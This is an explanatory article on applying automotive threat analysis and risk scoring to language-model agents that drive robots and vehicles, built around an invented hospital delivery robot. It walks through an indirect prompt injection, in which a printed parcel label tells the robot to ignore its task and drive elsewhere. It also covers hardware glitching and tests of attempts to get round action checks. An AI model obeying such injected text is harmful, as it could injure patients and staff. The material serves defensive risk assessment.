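# Threat modelling and risk scoring for AI agents that control robots and vehicles

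## What is an AI agent that controls a machine, and what is a threat analysis?

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack happens, who might attack a system, how they might do it, and what harm would follow. Risk scoring then grades these threats so that engineers know which to deal with first. Both are well established in software development, and they now also have to cover AI agents, built on language and vision models, that plan and issue commands for robots, vehicles and building equipment. An attacker who takes over one of these agents may be able to drive a machine into a person, which is a more serious harm than making a chatbot produce bad text.

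The car industry already has a standard procedure, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), for judging attacks on machines that can hurt people when hacked. After researchers broke into production cars, in some cases remotely, cybersecurity became part of engineering a vehicle over its whole life (Breier and Hou, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). The common standard is *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which engineers usually cite as ISO/SAE 21434. ISO is the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and SAE International is an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. They wrote TARA for the electronics of mass-produced road vehicles, so applying it to a robot run by a language model goes beyond its original purpose.

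### The parts of a physical agent

A physical agent is an AI agent whose outputs move a robot, vehicle or other machine. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adds that such an agent has a goal, has some freedom in how to reach it, and uses feedback from its physical effects to adjust its next actions. This excludes many robots. A factory arm that repeats one programmed weld all day may correct its position very precisely, but it chooses almost nothing for itself. An arm that receives a desired result, picks a grasp to suit the scene, detects that the grasp failed and tries another is much closer to an agent, though the difference is one of degree.

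The same monograph writes the choice of action as a formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, m_t,\, g,\, c_t,\, B)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The agent draws it from a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The policy depends on everything the sensors have observed ($o_{\le t}$), stored memory ($m_t$), the goal ($g$), the constraints in force ($c_t$) and the body ($B$), meaning the machine's sensors and motors. The action changes the physical world, which produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats. A security analyst can use the formula to identify where an attacker could tamper with the agent. Anyone who can write to the observations, memory, goal or constraints can change the action without access to the motors.

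The running example is an invented wheeled robot that carries medicines and samples between a hospital's pharmacy and its wards. Its layout is close to that of the ground robot that Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) modelled for their threat analysis in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*.

Suppose a nurse types a request for a robot to take the parcel in the pharmacy tray to ward 6. The robot's camera photographs the parcel label, and software turns the picture into text. A program on the hospital's server assembles a prompt, the block of text that goes to the planning model. The prompt contains the nurse's request, the label text, the robot's position, notes saved from earlier deliveries and some standing rules, such as a ban on entering operating theatres. The planning model is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and an outside company runs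 it in the cloud. Here it produces a plan made up of calls to skills, which are ready-made routines such as driving to a named place, calling the lift or unlocking the drawer. The server looks up each call in the skill library and sends the matching command to the robot by radio. A motor controller on the robot converts the command into wheel speeds and continually corrects them using its sensors.

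The controller is good at holding a speed, but it has no representation of nurses, parcels or wards, so it cannot detect when a well-formed command is a foolish one. The initial design also lacks a deterministic safety check, a fixed-rule component outside the AI model that blocks or limits commands before they reach the motors. Real hospital robots would presumably have something similar, but this example omits it at first to show later how much adding it helps.

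The delivery robot keeps the planning model and the controller separate. A vision-language-action model combines them, turning camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing perception, planning and control into one step. An engineer assessing a system with a separate planner can log the call that sends the robot to ward 6 and test it against a rule, whereas a vision-language-action model outputs a stream of movement values, and its scene description, reasoning and plan may never appear in readable form. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at SAE's 2026 congress, credits such end-to-end designs with greater computational efficiency but warns that they need more testing after development, because people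 can interpret less of what happens inside them.

### Agents already in use

Cars are a large-scale example. At the end of April 2026, Google began replacing its older voice assistant with Gemini, its language-model assistant, in cars that come with Google's software (Agnihotri, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, 2026). General Motors alone plans to bring Gemini to roughly 4 million vehicles from model year 2022 onwards (Lacsina, *Google Gemini is rolling out to millions of vehicles*). Existing cars receive it as a download, so a car can gain a language model years after leaving the factory. GM also intends to launch its own assistant later in 2026, which will work alongside Gemini (Walford, *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, 2026).

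In-car assistants control little of the car so far. Kumari's *Cars with Google built-in get Gemini for natural interactions, car control* reports that drivers can change the temperature or the defroster by describing how they feel. Gadget Hacks' *Google Gemini AI in Cars* describes a narrower GM rollout that covers navigation, messaging, email and media, and reports that neither Google nor GM has detailed any vehicle-control features in it. Both accounts may be right, since Google warns on its help page that functions vary by manufacturer. The same page tells drivers not to rely on Gemini for critical information. On this evidence, the assistant is a physical agent in that it can run the heater, but it influences where the car goes only through a driver who follows its directions.

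Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, distinguish a vehicle's autonomy, its ability to drive without outside control, from its agency, its ability to interpret goals, weigh alternatives and use outside tools. A car can have a lot of one and little of the other. Automation levels would therefore miss an AI assistant in a car that a human still drives.

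Robots make up the other large group. Li and colleagues list mobile robots that move materials through warehouses, arms that adapt to varying factory tasks, inspection drones and assistive robots in healthcare. Not all of these run on language models, and some are more like the welding arm than the delivery robot. The panel also acknowledged that many systems impress in controlled demonstrations and then struggle in live operation. A change of lighting or a slightly moved sensor can be enough to expose a weakness.

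### Why text can cause a collision

For most of its history, safety engineering has guarded against accidents, such as those caused by a worn part, a software fault or a driver's mistake. Guarding against people who mean to do damage has been the job of security engineers. Protection against accidents does not automatically protect against deliberate attacks. For example, Breier and Hou describe how some car processors run the same computation twice in parallel and compare the results. These processors are certified to the industry's highest safety level, yet researchers have shown that deliberately induced faults can defeat them.

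The two jobs can no longer be kept apart in a physical agent, because text can lead to motion. Nagaraja and colleagues note that an injected instruction that would only produce misleading text in a chatbot can, in a robot, contribute to a collision or send the machine into a restricted zone. The attacker does not need to break into the motor controller. Manipulating information that the planning model relies on may be enough, because the robot's own software then carries out the resulting plan.

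The most important way of doing this is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In the delivery robot, the nurse's request and the words on the parcel label reach the model in the same prompt. Only the nurse's request is an order, but nothing about text itself guarantees that the model will treat the label as mere information. If someone prints a label that tells the robot to ignore its current task and drive to the main entrance, the model may return a plan that does so. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker would instead type the instruction into the nurse's own screen.

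Liu and colleagues distinguish the label attack from attacks on the camera image. In the label attack, the camera works and the software reads the text correctly, but the model then gives the text authority it should not have. In the other attacks, someone shines a light at the lens or prints a pattern that corrupts the image itself. A better camera might help against the pattern, but it would not stop the label attack.

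Besides labels, Nagaraja and colleagues consider outside services that return doctored content. The hospital's server may call such a service, or the cloud model may call it on the provider's side while working out an answer, in which case the content reaches the model without passing through the hospital's server. Cars now have similar channels. Since October 2026, Gemini in the car can draw on the driver's email and calendar. Leong (2026), in *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto*, gives the example of a driver who asks to go to the doctor and gets a route to the address in a calendar invite. Other people write emails and invites, so an attack could start there, although that alone does not show that it would succeed (the attacks researchers have carried out are a separate matter).

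The physical setting both hinders and helps an attacker. The text or object has to work from the right angle and distance and in ordinary light, which is harder than pasting a sentence into a chat window. But Liu and colleagues point out that errors accumulate, because a small deviation changes what the camera sees next, which can enlarge the following deviation. Defences also have very little time to act, and some results, such as a fall, are irreversible.

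### The vocabulary of a threat analysis

Engineers start a TARA by defining the item, which is the system or set of systems they will assess. In a car, the item performs a function of the whole vehicle, such as braking. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, say the definition should include the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and the assumptions made, such as that messages are encrypted.

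The boundary of the item is hard to draw for the delivery robot because its planning model runs on a back-end server. ISO/SAE place systems outside the vehicle, including such servers, beyond the scope of the standard, although analysts may consider them. If the hospital leaves the server out, the analysis covers only a motorised trolley that obeys radio commands, but including it brings in a model that another company owns and can change. The standard also concerns harm to road users, so the hospital has to substitute patients, visitors and staff.

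A braking example from Abouelnaga and Jakobs shows how the other terms fit together. An asset is something whose compromise would cause harm, here the data that travels to the brakes. Assets have security properties, mainly confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when the system needs it). The damage scenario is the harmful outcome, in which the car brakes fully at high speed when nobody asked it to and collides with another vehicle. The threat scenario is how the loss of a security property leads to that damage. In this case, forged messages to the brake's control unit compromise the integrity of the brake data. An attack path lists the attacker's steps, including how they got onto the car's internal network.

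The impact rating describes how severely the damage scenario would affect safety, money, operation and privacy. Attack feasibility is how easily someone could carry out the attack path. Analysts often estimate it from attack potential, which is the effort an attack needs in time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment. The more effort an attack needs, the lower its feasibility. Analysts combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The risk that remains once controls are in place is called the residual risk.

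A trust boundary is a line in a system model where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The term comes from software threat modelling and is not in ISO/SAE's list of definitions. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one boundary around the local server and another around the robot. They leave the cloud model outside both and treat it throughout as an untrusted adviser. In the hospital, the label text crosses a trust boundary on its way into the prompt, the plan crosses one on its way back from the cloud, and the drive command crosses another on its way to the wheels.

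### The seven activities

Breier and Hou give the activities of a TARA in the following order. For the delivery robot they might run like this.

1. Asset identification. The team lists what an attacker could compromise: the drive commands, the stored delivery notes, the skill library, the patient names on the labels. Damage scenarios belong to this activity as well, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). One of them is that the robot knocks over a patient with a walking frame.
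2. Threat scenario identification. For each asset the team asks how a security property could fail. Text on a parcel could alter the plan, and the drive commands would then lose their integrity.
3. Impact rating. The team judges how bad the patient's fall would be. It can do this without knowing how the attack works.
4. Attack path analysis. Someone prints a label with an instruction on it, sticks it on a parcel and leaves the parcel in the pharmacy tray; the camera reads it, the model's plan follows it, and the robot sets off at speed down a busy corridor. Analysts can work downwards from the threat scenario to paths like this one, or upwards from a known weakness.
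5. Attack feasibility rating. Printing a label is cheap. Finding a wording that the model reliably follows may take many attempts, and the attacker needs access to the tray.
6. Risk value determination. The team combines the two ratings into one number for the threat scenario.
7. Risk treatment decision. The hospital avoids the risk, reduces it, shares it or retains it. It could give up reading labels altogether, cap the robot's speed, agree with the model's provider who bears which part of the risk, or accept things as they are.

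Abouelnaga and Jakobs count six activities because their list ends at the risk value. The seventh is worth keeping separate because it requires someone to decide how to respond to that value.

The fourth activity also shows a difference between the robot and the brakes. In the braking example, an attacker forges a message, and the natural remedy is to make the control unit check who sent it. In the label attack, the camera's report is accurate, the model's answer arrives unaltered, and the command to the wheels comes from the hospital's server, so checks on the sender would pass at every stage. A team that listed only the radio link as an asset, because commands travel over it, would therefore miss this attack path. It also has to list the plan as an asset that an attacker can corrupt.

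If the hospital decides to share the risk, or to retain it based on an assumption, the team records the reasons as what the standard calls a cybersecurity claim, which the team can then monitor. For the delivery robot, such a claim might be that only pharmacy staff put parcels in the tray.

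## How does the automotive method turn an attack into a risk value?

The hospital's team now has a list of ways an attacker could use its delivery robot to harm a patient, and it has to decide which to deal with first. To compare them, the team needs rules for rating each attack's impact and feasibility and for combining the two ratings into a risk value.

A company can use its own point values and tables and still comply with the ISO/SAE standard, because those in the standard appear only as examples in annexes. The standard marks each provision as a requirement, a recommendation or a permission. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues note that it requires ratings of impact and feasibility but doesn't name a specific method for either.

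| Step | Requirement | Example only, or the company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Rate each damage scenario for safety, financial, operational and privacy damage on four levels; take the safety level from ISO 26262 | Extra categories; how to merge the ratings |
| Attack feasibility | Rate each attack path on four levels | Three ways to arrive at the level, with their points and cut-offs |
| Several paths to one threat | None | Use the highest feasibility |
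| Risk value | Derive a whole number from 1 to 5 from impact and feasibility | The risk matrix |
| Treatment | Choose to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | The risk value at which to act |

### How bad the damage would be

The four impact levels are negligible, moderate, major and severe. For safety, they follow the injury classes of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on accidents caused by malfunctioning electronics. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a help page for engineering software, lists the classes as no injury, light and moderate injuries, severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and injuries that are fatal or leave survival uncertain. The highest class, S3, corresponds to the severe impact level.

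Suppose the robot drives at full speed into a patient using a walking frame. Many people would only be bruised, but a frail patient may not survive a broken hip, so the team rates the safety impact as severe. The collision might also destroy a blood sample, which the team could rate as a moderate operational impact.

A team may consider whether people could avoid the harm, if it justifies doing so. *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) averages the severity of the injury with its controllability, meaning how likely someone is to regain enough control to prevent it. Both are scored from 0 to 3, with 3 the worst. In one example, a car's headlamps go out in a dim car park and the car hits a pedestrian at under 15 km/h. Severity is 2 with or without ice on the ground, but ice worsens controllability from 1 to 3, so the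 impact rises from 1.5 to 2.5. In the hospital, a nurse could step out of the robot's way but the patient with the walking frame could not, which supports the severe rating. A drawback of averaging is that a fatal collision that people could easily avoid would score only 1.5.

The company also decides how to combine the ratings from the four categories. Most use the highest, according to the software vendor itemis, so a trivial privacy rating doesn't lower the combined rating of an attack that could cause severe injury. *Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment (TARA) Analysis of an Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Della Monica, Munjal and colleagues, 2025) rated all four categories for an automatic braking system and then concentrated on the safety risks.

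### How much effort the attack would take

The most detailed way to rate feasibility uses attack potential. The idea comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products, and smart card evaluators use a refined version. The analyst gives points for each of the five kinds of effort, with more points for greater effort, and adds them up. A high total therefore means low feasibility.

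| Elapsed time | Specialist expertise | Knowledge of the item | Window of opportunity | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day: 0 | Layman: 0 | Public: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Up to 1 week: 1 | Proficient: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Easy: 1 | Specialised: 4 |
| Up to 1 month: 4 | Expert: 6 | Confidential: 7 | Moderate: 4 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Up to 6 months: 17 | Multiple experts: 8 | Strictly confidential: 11 | Difficult: 10 | Multiple bespoke: 9 |
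| Over 6 months: 19 | | | | |

A total of 0 to 13 means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Breier and Hou give the same values and cut-offs as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023).

The points rise unevenly, most visibly in the time column, where the step from one month to six adds 13. Most of that jump comes from the width of the band, since the scale adds about a point a week during the first month and a little over half a point a week over the next five months. But a five-week attack scores the same 17 points as a six-month one, and those points alone are enough to rule out a high rating.

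The points in the other columns are best understood as weights for how much each requirement reduces the number of possible attackers. Needing information that only a few individuals hold (11) presumably excludes more people than needing experts in several fields (8), and needing several experts instead of one adds only 2 points. These weights are conventions, and other scales use different ones. Abouelnaga and Jakobs's comparison of methods shows that EVITA, an earlier project on the security of car networks, gives 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months. Using the wrong table could therefore change an attack's rating by a whole level.

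The feasibility bands are also uneven, with high covering 14 possible totals, medium six and low five. The high band is wide because it combines two classes of required attack potential that Abouelnaga and Jakobs list separately under ISO/IEC 18045, "basic" (0 to 9 points) and "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13).

The team can now score two threats to the robot. One is the parcel label with an instruction that the planning model follows. The other is tampering through the maintenance port, a socket that technicians use to service the motor controller. A lock protects the port, but an attacker can briefly disturb the chip's power supply (a voltage glitch) so that the chip skips the lock check, then load altered software that drives the wheels too fast.

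| Factor | Text on a parcel label | Tampering through the maintenance port |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week of trying out wordings: 1 | Up to a month of work on the lock: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient; knows how language models respond to prompts: 3 | Expert in electronics and software: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Restricted; needs the service manual: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy; leaves a parcel in the tray: 1 | Moderate; needs the robot during servicing: 4 |
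| Equipment | Standard; a printer: 0 | Specialised; glitching equipment: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 21 |
| Attack feasibility | High | Low |

Neither total is a probability. Unger and colleagues avoid the word "probability" because nobody can compute feasibility as a statistical percentage. The five factors also leave out motive, so the label attack scores 5 whether or not anyone wants to hurt a patient.

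### When several paths lead to the same threat

Someone could also corrupt the robot's plan by breaking into the company that runs the planning model, which might take several experts many months. The standard's example rule gives a threat scenario the highest feasibility among its attack paths, so the label attack keeps this threat's feasibility at high. This makes sense because an attacker can choose the easiest path. If the team averaged the paths instead, it could lower the threat's risk value by listing more paths that are unlikely to work.

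Steps within one path need a different rule, because the attacker has to complete all of them. In EVITA, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, a combination of steps takes the feasibility of its hardest step. Unger and colleagues instead add up the steps' points. If two highly feasible steps are worth 11 points each, the hardest-step rule rates the pair's feasibility as high, while addition gives 22 points and rates it as low. Addition seems to understate feasibility when both steps need the same expert, because it counts that person's skill twice. The hardest-step rule overstates feasibility because it ignores the extra work of completing the other steps.

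Breier and Hou turn the idea of the easiest path into a test that doesn't use points. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and demands no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. The harder path cannot raise the risk while the easier one exists. If the team can close the easier path, it should do that first and then reassess the harder one, which may have become the easiest that remains. The harder path needs no separate work if no control can close the easier one.

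The label attack requires less of the attacker than the port attack on all five factors. The team still has to score both, because altered controller software from the port attack could keep the wheels turning after the server sends a stop command, which a bad delivery plan from the label attack could not do.

### From two ratings to one number

The standard's example matrix combines impact and feasibility as follows.

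| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The team rated the patient's fall as severe, which gives the label attack a risk value of 5 and the port attack a value of 3. If the team had rated it major, the values would be 4 and 2.

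The port's result is the more fragile of the two. If the service manual leaked onto the internet, knowledge would drop from 3 points to 0, the total from 21 to 18, and the feasibility would become medium, which raises the risk to 4. The label's total could rise by eight points without leaving the high band. Such cut-offs can hide large differences and exaggerate small ones, which is why Merola and colleagues replace them with overlapping ranges, so that a path near a boundary counts as partly low and partly medium. (Risk matrices also face broader criticism.)

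*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* reproduces part of the standard's own worked example, a headlamp system. In one attack, someone enters through the car's Bluetooth connection and forges a command that turns the headlamps off at night. The car may then hit a tree, so the impact is severe, and with medium feasibility the risk value is 4. In another attack, someone floods the car's network with messages and the automatic high beam stays dipped. The operational impact is moderate and the feasibility is low, so the risk value is 2. The paper also rates both attacks with its own matrix, using likelihood and skill levels from a public catalogue of attack patterns. There, the forged command scores 3 and the flooding still scores 2.

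### Deciding what to do about the number

The company uses the risk value to help decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain a risk, but it sets the threshold itself. Breier and Hou say that, in their experience, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. Under that policy, the hospital would have to reduce the risk from both attacks.

If a company decides to reduce a risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, as Kayashima and colleagues explain. This is a high-level requirement from which engineers derive more detailed ones. For the label attack, the goal might be that text on a parcel must never change the robot's destination. Sharing a risk, usually through a contract or insurance, suits financial damage better than injuries. In the hospital, an insurer could pay for a patient's treatment, but the label attack would remain just as easy and the fall just as bad.

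### The same attack under other approaches

The standard's annex also describes two quicker ways to rate feasibility. One borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scheme for grading the severity of security weaknesses. CVSS covers both exploitability and impact, but a TARA rates impact separately, so this approach takes only the exploitability score:

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

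$V$ is the attack vector, or where the attacker has to be (0.85 for an attack over a network, 0.62 for an adjacent position such as Bluetooth range, 0.55 for local access and 0.20 for physical access). $C$ is the complexity of the attack (0.77 if low, 0.44 if high). $P$ is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand (0.85 for none, 0.62 for low, 0.27 for high), and $U$ is whether another person has to take part (0.85 if not, 0.62 if so). Merola and colleagues give the standard's example cut-offs for feasibility: a score of 2.96 or more is high, 2.00 to 2.95 medium, 1.06 to 1.99 low, and anything below that very low. The weights come from version 3.1 of CVSS. *ACTISM* (2024), an automotive threat-modelling method, uses that version rather than 4.0 because its developers' tools and processes still use 3.1 more widely.

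The remaining approach rates feasibility by attack vector alone. It rates network attacks high, adjacent attacks medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low.

The quicker approaches handle the robot's two threats badly. The port attack is clearly physical. The label attack is harder to classify, because the attacker has to place an object in front of the robot's camera but never touches the robot, and the text then travels over a network to the cloud model. For the CVSS score, we assume that the label attack has low complexity and needs no privileges, but depends on a nurse sending the robot to collect the parcel. The port attack has high complexity and needs neither privileges nor another person's help.

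| Approach | Label, as a physical attack | Label, as a network attack | Maintenance port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | 5 points, high: risk 5 | 5 points, high: risk 5 | 21 points, low: risk 3 |
| CVSS exploitability | 0.67, very low: risk 2 | 2.84, medium: risk 4 | 0.52, very low: risk 2 |
| Attack vector | Very low: risk 2 | High: risk 5 | Very low: risk 2 |

If the team treats the printed label as a physical attack, both quicker approaches give it the same risk value as the attack that takes a month of expert electronics work. A hospital that acts only on risk values of 3 or higher would then do nothing about either attack.

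Breier and Hou found this problem in their 2026 guide to attacks on automotive hardware. Under CVSS, a physical attack scores at most 0.91, even if it is simple and needs no privileges or help, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. In their model of a car's gateway computer, an open debugging port exposes a secret that all cars of the type share. The attack-potential approach gives this a risk value of 4, whereas the quicker CVSS and attack-vector approaches give it 1. Breier and Hou also examined ten successful published attacks on automotive components, all of which depended on physical access. Both quicker approaches would rate all ten as very low. Because the sample contains only successes, it cannot show how often such a rating would be right, but it does show that the need for physical access is a poor reason to dismiss an attack.

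A different weakness of attack potential is that the result depends heavily on which attacker the team imagines. Breier and Hou show this with an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a chip's check that its software is genuine. The risk values below assume major impact.

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low | 1 |
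| A follower who must remove and refit the part unnoticed | 21 | Low | 2 |
| A follower in a repair workshop | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| A follower who owns the vehicle or a spare unit | 11 | High | 4 |

The chip is the same in every row. The first attacker spends months finding the right position and timing for the pulse, and later attackers can then follow the published procedure. Smart-card evaluators rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but the car standard does not. Breier and Hou chose the point levels themselves, based on published attacks, and acknowledge that other analysts may choose differently.

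They propose rating a hardware attack by how hard it is to repeat once someone else has discovered it, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires the discovery work again. The team should also assume the attacker has the widest access of anyone who could cause the damage, and treat knowledge of the item as public unless evidence shows otherwise. Most importantly, a design gets no credit for resisting an attack until the necessary evidence exists. How strong that evidence must be depends mainly on the impact and on whether a successful attack would spread to other units or defeat a check that other protections rely on. A written argument is enough in minor cases. More serious cases need a documented evaluation, and the most serious need test results on representative hardware.

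These rules raise the risk value of the robot's maintenance port from 3 to 5, the same as the label attack. Someone who repeats a published voltage glitch in a workshop needs up to a week (1), proficient skills (3), no restricted knowledge (0), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total falls from 21 to 12, so feasibility rises to high. Because the lock protects all the software on the controller and the impact is severe, the hospital could return to the lower value only if tests on a representative robot showed that the lock withstands the glitch.

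## What is being assessed when the model, the tools and the body can all change?

The hospital's team gave the label attack a risk value of 5, but that value applies only to one version of the robot, with a particular planning model and set of skills, and no arm. If the provider replaces the model next month, the team can't know whether the 5 still holds until it reassesses the attack. Carmakers have a milder form of this problem, and they start by writing down exactly what they are assessing.

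### How a car team fixes its item

The standard's headlamp example shows what an item definition contains. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) works through the example using a draft of the standard. The item's functions are to switch the headlamps when the driver asks and to dip the high beam when another vehicle approaches. Its preliminary architecture has a control unit that sends the request, a switch that powers the lamps, a camera that detects oncoming vehicles and a network that carries the messages. A gateway links this network to the rest of the car. The Bluetooth and cellular connections and the diagnostic socket are outside the item's boundary, but the team defining the item still records them because an attacker could enter through them. The team also records its assumptions about the operating environment.

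This suits a car because the carmaker has chosen every control unit, knows its supplier and can look up its software. Parts such as headlamps also keep the same function after the car leaves the factory.

Those details can change the risk value even when two cars look the same on a diagram, so a value copied from one car to the other may be wrong. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that disables the door controls in two cars. In both, the attacker goes from the entertainment system through the gateway to the unit that controls the doors. One car's gateway used an outdated encryption library with a publicly known flaw. The other car's gateway had a newer library, but it also had an exposed debugging connection and a flaw in its operating system. The researchers carried out working attacks on both cars.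 They rated the impact as major for both, but feasibility was medium for the first car and high for the second, so the risk values were 3 and 4.

Cars are losing some of this stability. In a software-defined vehicle, the maker can add or change functions by sending new software to cars already on the road. More than 70% of the experts surveyed for *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) rated these remote updates as highly critical for security. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) ranks them as the most critical challenge, since one compromised update could affect millions of vehicles. Both findings are expert judgements, not counts of attacks. Carmakers, suppliers, telecoms operators and cloud providers all take part in an update, and each may use different security protocols. Still, a carmaker normally decides when its own update goes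 out, whereas the hospital does not control when its planning model changes.

### What can change in a physical agent

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that three assumptions fail for robots that keep learning: that a model's name identifies a fixed model, that the authority granted at deployment still matches what the agent can do, and that the agent stays in one body.

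The hospital's most immediate difficulty is that the same model name can refer to a different model from one month to the next, because providers retire and replace the models on their servers on their own schedules. Qin and colleagues know of no documented robot incident that this has caused. The hospital could try to detect a replacement by regularly asking the model a fixed set of test questions, but this may not work. When the researchers put 24 questions about an agent's permitted conduct to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, the answers were identical. A harder set might have distinguished the two models, though any fixed set covers only the behaviour it asks about. For a TARA, whether the attacks have become easier matters more than which model is answering, so the hospital's test set should include parcel labels with instructions on them.

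Where the model runs can also change. Google DeepMind offers its Gemini Robotics models in a cloud version and a version that runs on the robot. *Adaptive and Resource-efficient Agentic AI Systems for Mobile and Embedded Devices* (Liu, Wu et al., 2025) surveys techniques that change a model while it is running, for example by skipping some of its layers when power, memory or network capacity is short. If the delivery robot switched to a small onboard model whenever it lost its signal in the lift, an attacker on the network could no longer alter the plan in transit. But someone with access to the robot could tamper with the model, and the plan might never reach the hospital's server.

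A robot can gain new skills without a software release from its manufacturer. ASPIRE, a robot agent from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes its own skills from records of its past actions and keeps those that pass testing. According to Qin and colleagues, this raised its success rate on long tasks it had not seen before from 4% to 31%. They also point out that the published system has no permission boundary for the skills it acquires.

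Memory can change behaviour even less noticeably. If the delivery robot saves a note that the lift near ward 6 is slow, this affects its route and little else. But a note that people at the main entrance may redirect deliveries would give strangers some control over the robot, although nobody has changed the model or installed any software.

The same model can control several kinds of body. A sudden turn that is harmless in a small inspection robot could injure someone if a heavy trolley made it, so an impact rating for one body doesn't carry over to another that runs the same model.

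In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) describe agents that would revise their own memory, tasks, models and bodies, but acknowledge that no existing system does all of this. They consider memory updating relatively feasible and models that redesign themselves the least mature part. The hospital should expect to assess replaced models, new notes and new skills long before a robot that redesigns itself.

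### Drawing the boundary around data or authority

One answer is to draw the boundary around data flows. The hospital could reuse the trust boundaries of Nagaraja and colleagues, with the skill library and saved notes inside and the cloud model outside. These boundaries stay valid when the model changes because they never depended on the old model behaving well. The hospital can also draw them without knowing how the model works.

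However, the risk can change while the diagram stays the same. If the new model is more likely to follow instructions on parcel labels, the arrows from the camera to the server and from the server to the cloud don't change. A new skill may not change the diagram either, since it is added to a library already shown there. Nagaraja and colleagues also exclude attacks on the model's supply chain, such as poisoned training data, so a hospital that uses their boundary has to cover those separately.

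Qin and colleagues would instead define the agent by what it may do. Their "boundary contract" records the agent's purpose, its prohibitions, its authority, the skills and kinds of memory it may have, the bodies it may use and who may update it. The agent can learn freely within the contract, and the system logs each change. New authority, a new body or a new model supplier requires the operator's signature. Software outside the model enforces the contract by intercepting each proposed action and working out what the action would affect.

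Qin and colleagues tested this kind of enforcement in software, using 32 attempts to get round it. A check based only on an action's name let 75% of them through, while one that traced what the action touched let none through. As an alternative, they tried teaching models the operator's rules. Small models mostly became more cautious in general, and the two larger ones behaved much the same with or without the rules. They concluded that authorisation can't rely on the model's judgement alone.

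These results support putting the boundary outside the model, but they don't show that the scheme would work on a robot. The perfect score depends on correctly working out every action's effect, which is feasible for a restricted set of structured commands but unsolved for open-ended ones. Physical effects seem harder still to work out, because a drive command that is safe in an empty corridor is dangerous in a crowded one. The researchers disclose that they built the systems they cite as examples, and they know of no demonstration that follows a single robot through its whole life under such a contract.

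An authority boundary helps a TARA mainly by keeping its impact ratings stable. If the robot can never open a ward's outer door, the team doesn't need to rate what would happen if it did. The boundary is much less useful for rating feasibility. A robot that obeys a malicious label and drives at full speed down a permitted corridor may injure a patient without exceeding its authority.

### Assessing the model as a component

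Another approach is to assess the model once, under stated assumptions, and check those assumptions in each robot that uses it. Car suppliers already do something similar when they develop a part "out of context", using generic assumptions about its surroundings before they know which car it will go into (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023, *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*).

A model provider might assume, for example, that only authorised users can write to the prompt and that a deterministic safety check examines every command before it reaches the motors. The delivery robot violates both assumptions because it puts label text into the prompt and has no such check. The hospital would therefore learn very little about its own robot from a favourable assessment of the model, though the team could use the assessment to see what to fix.

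The hospital also has to redo the supplier's impact ratings, because the supplier doesn't know what surrounds the component. Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, propose a formula for this:

$$I_{\text{vehicle}} = \gamma \,\log_b\left(I_{\text{supplier}} + \varepsilon\right)$$

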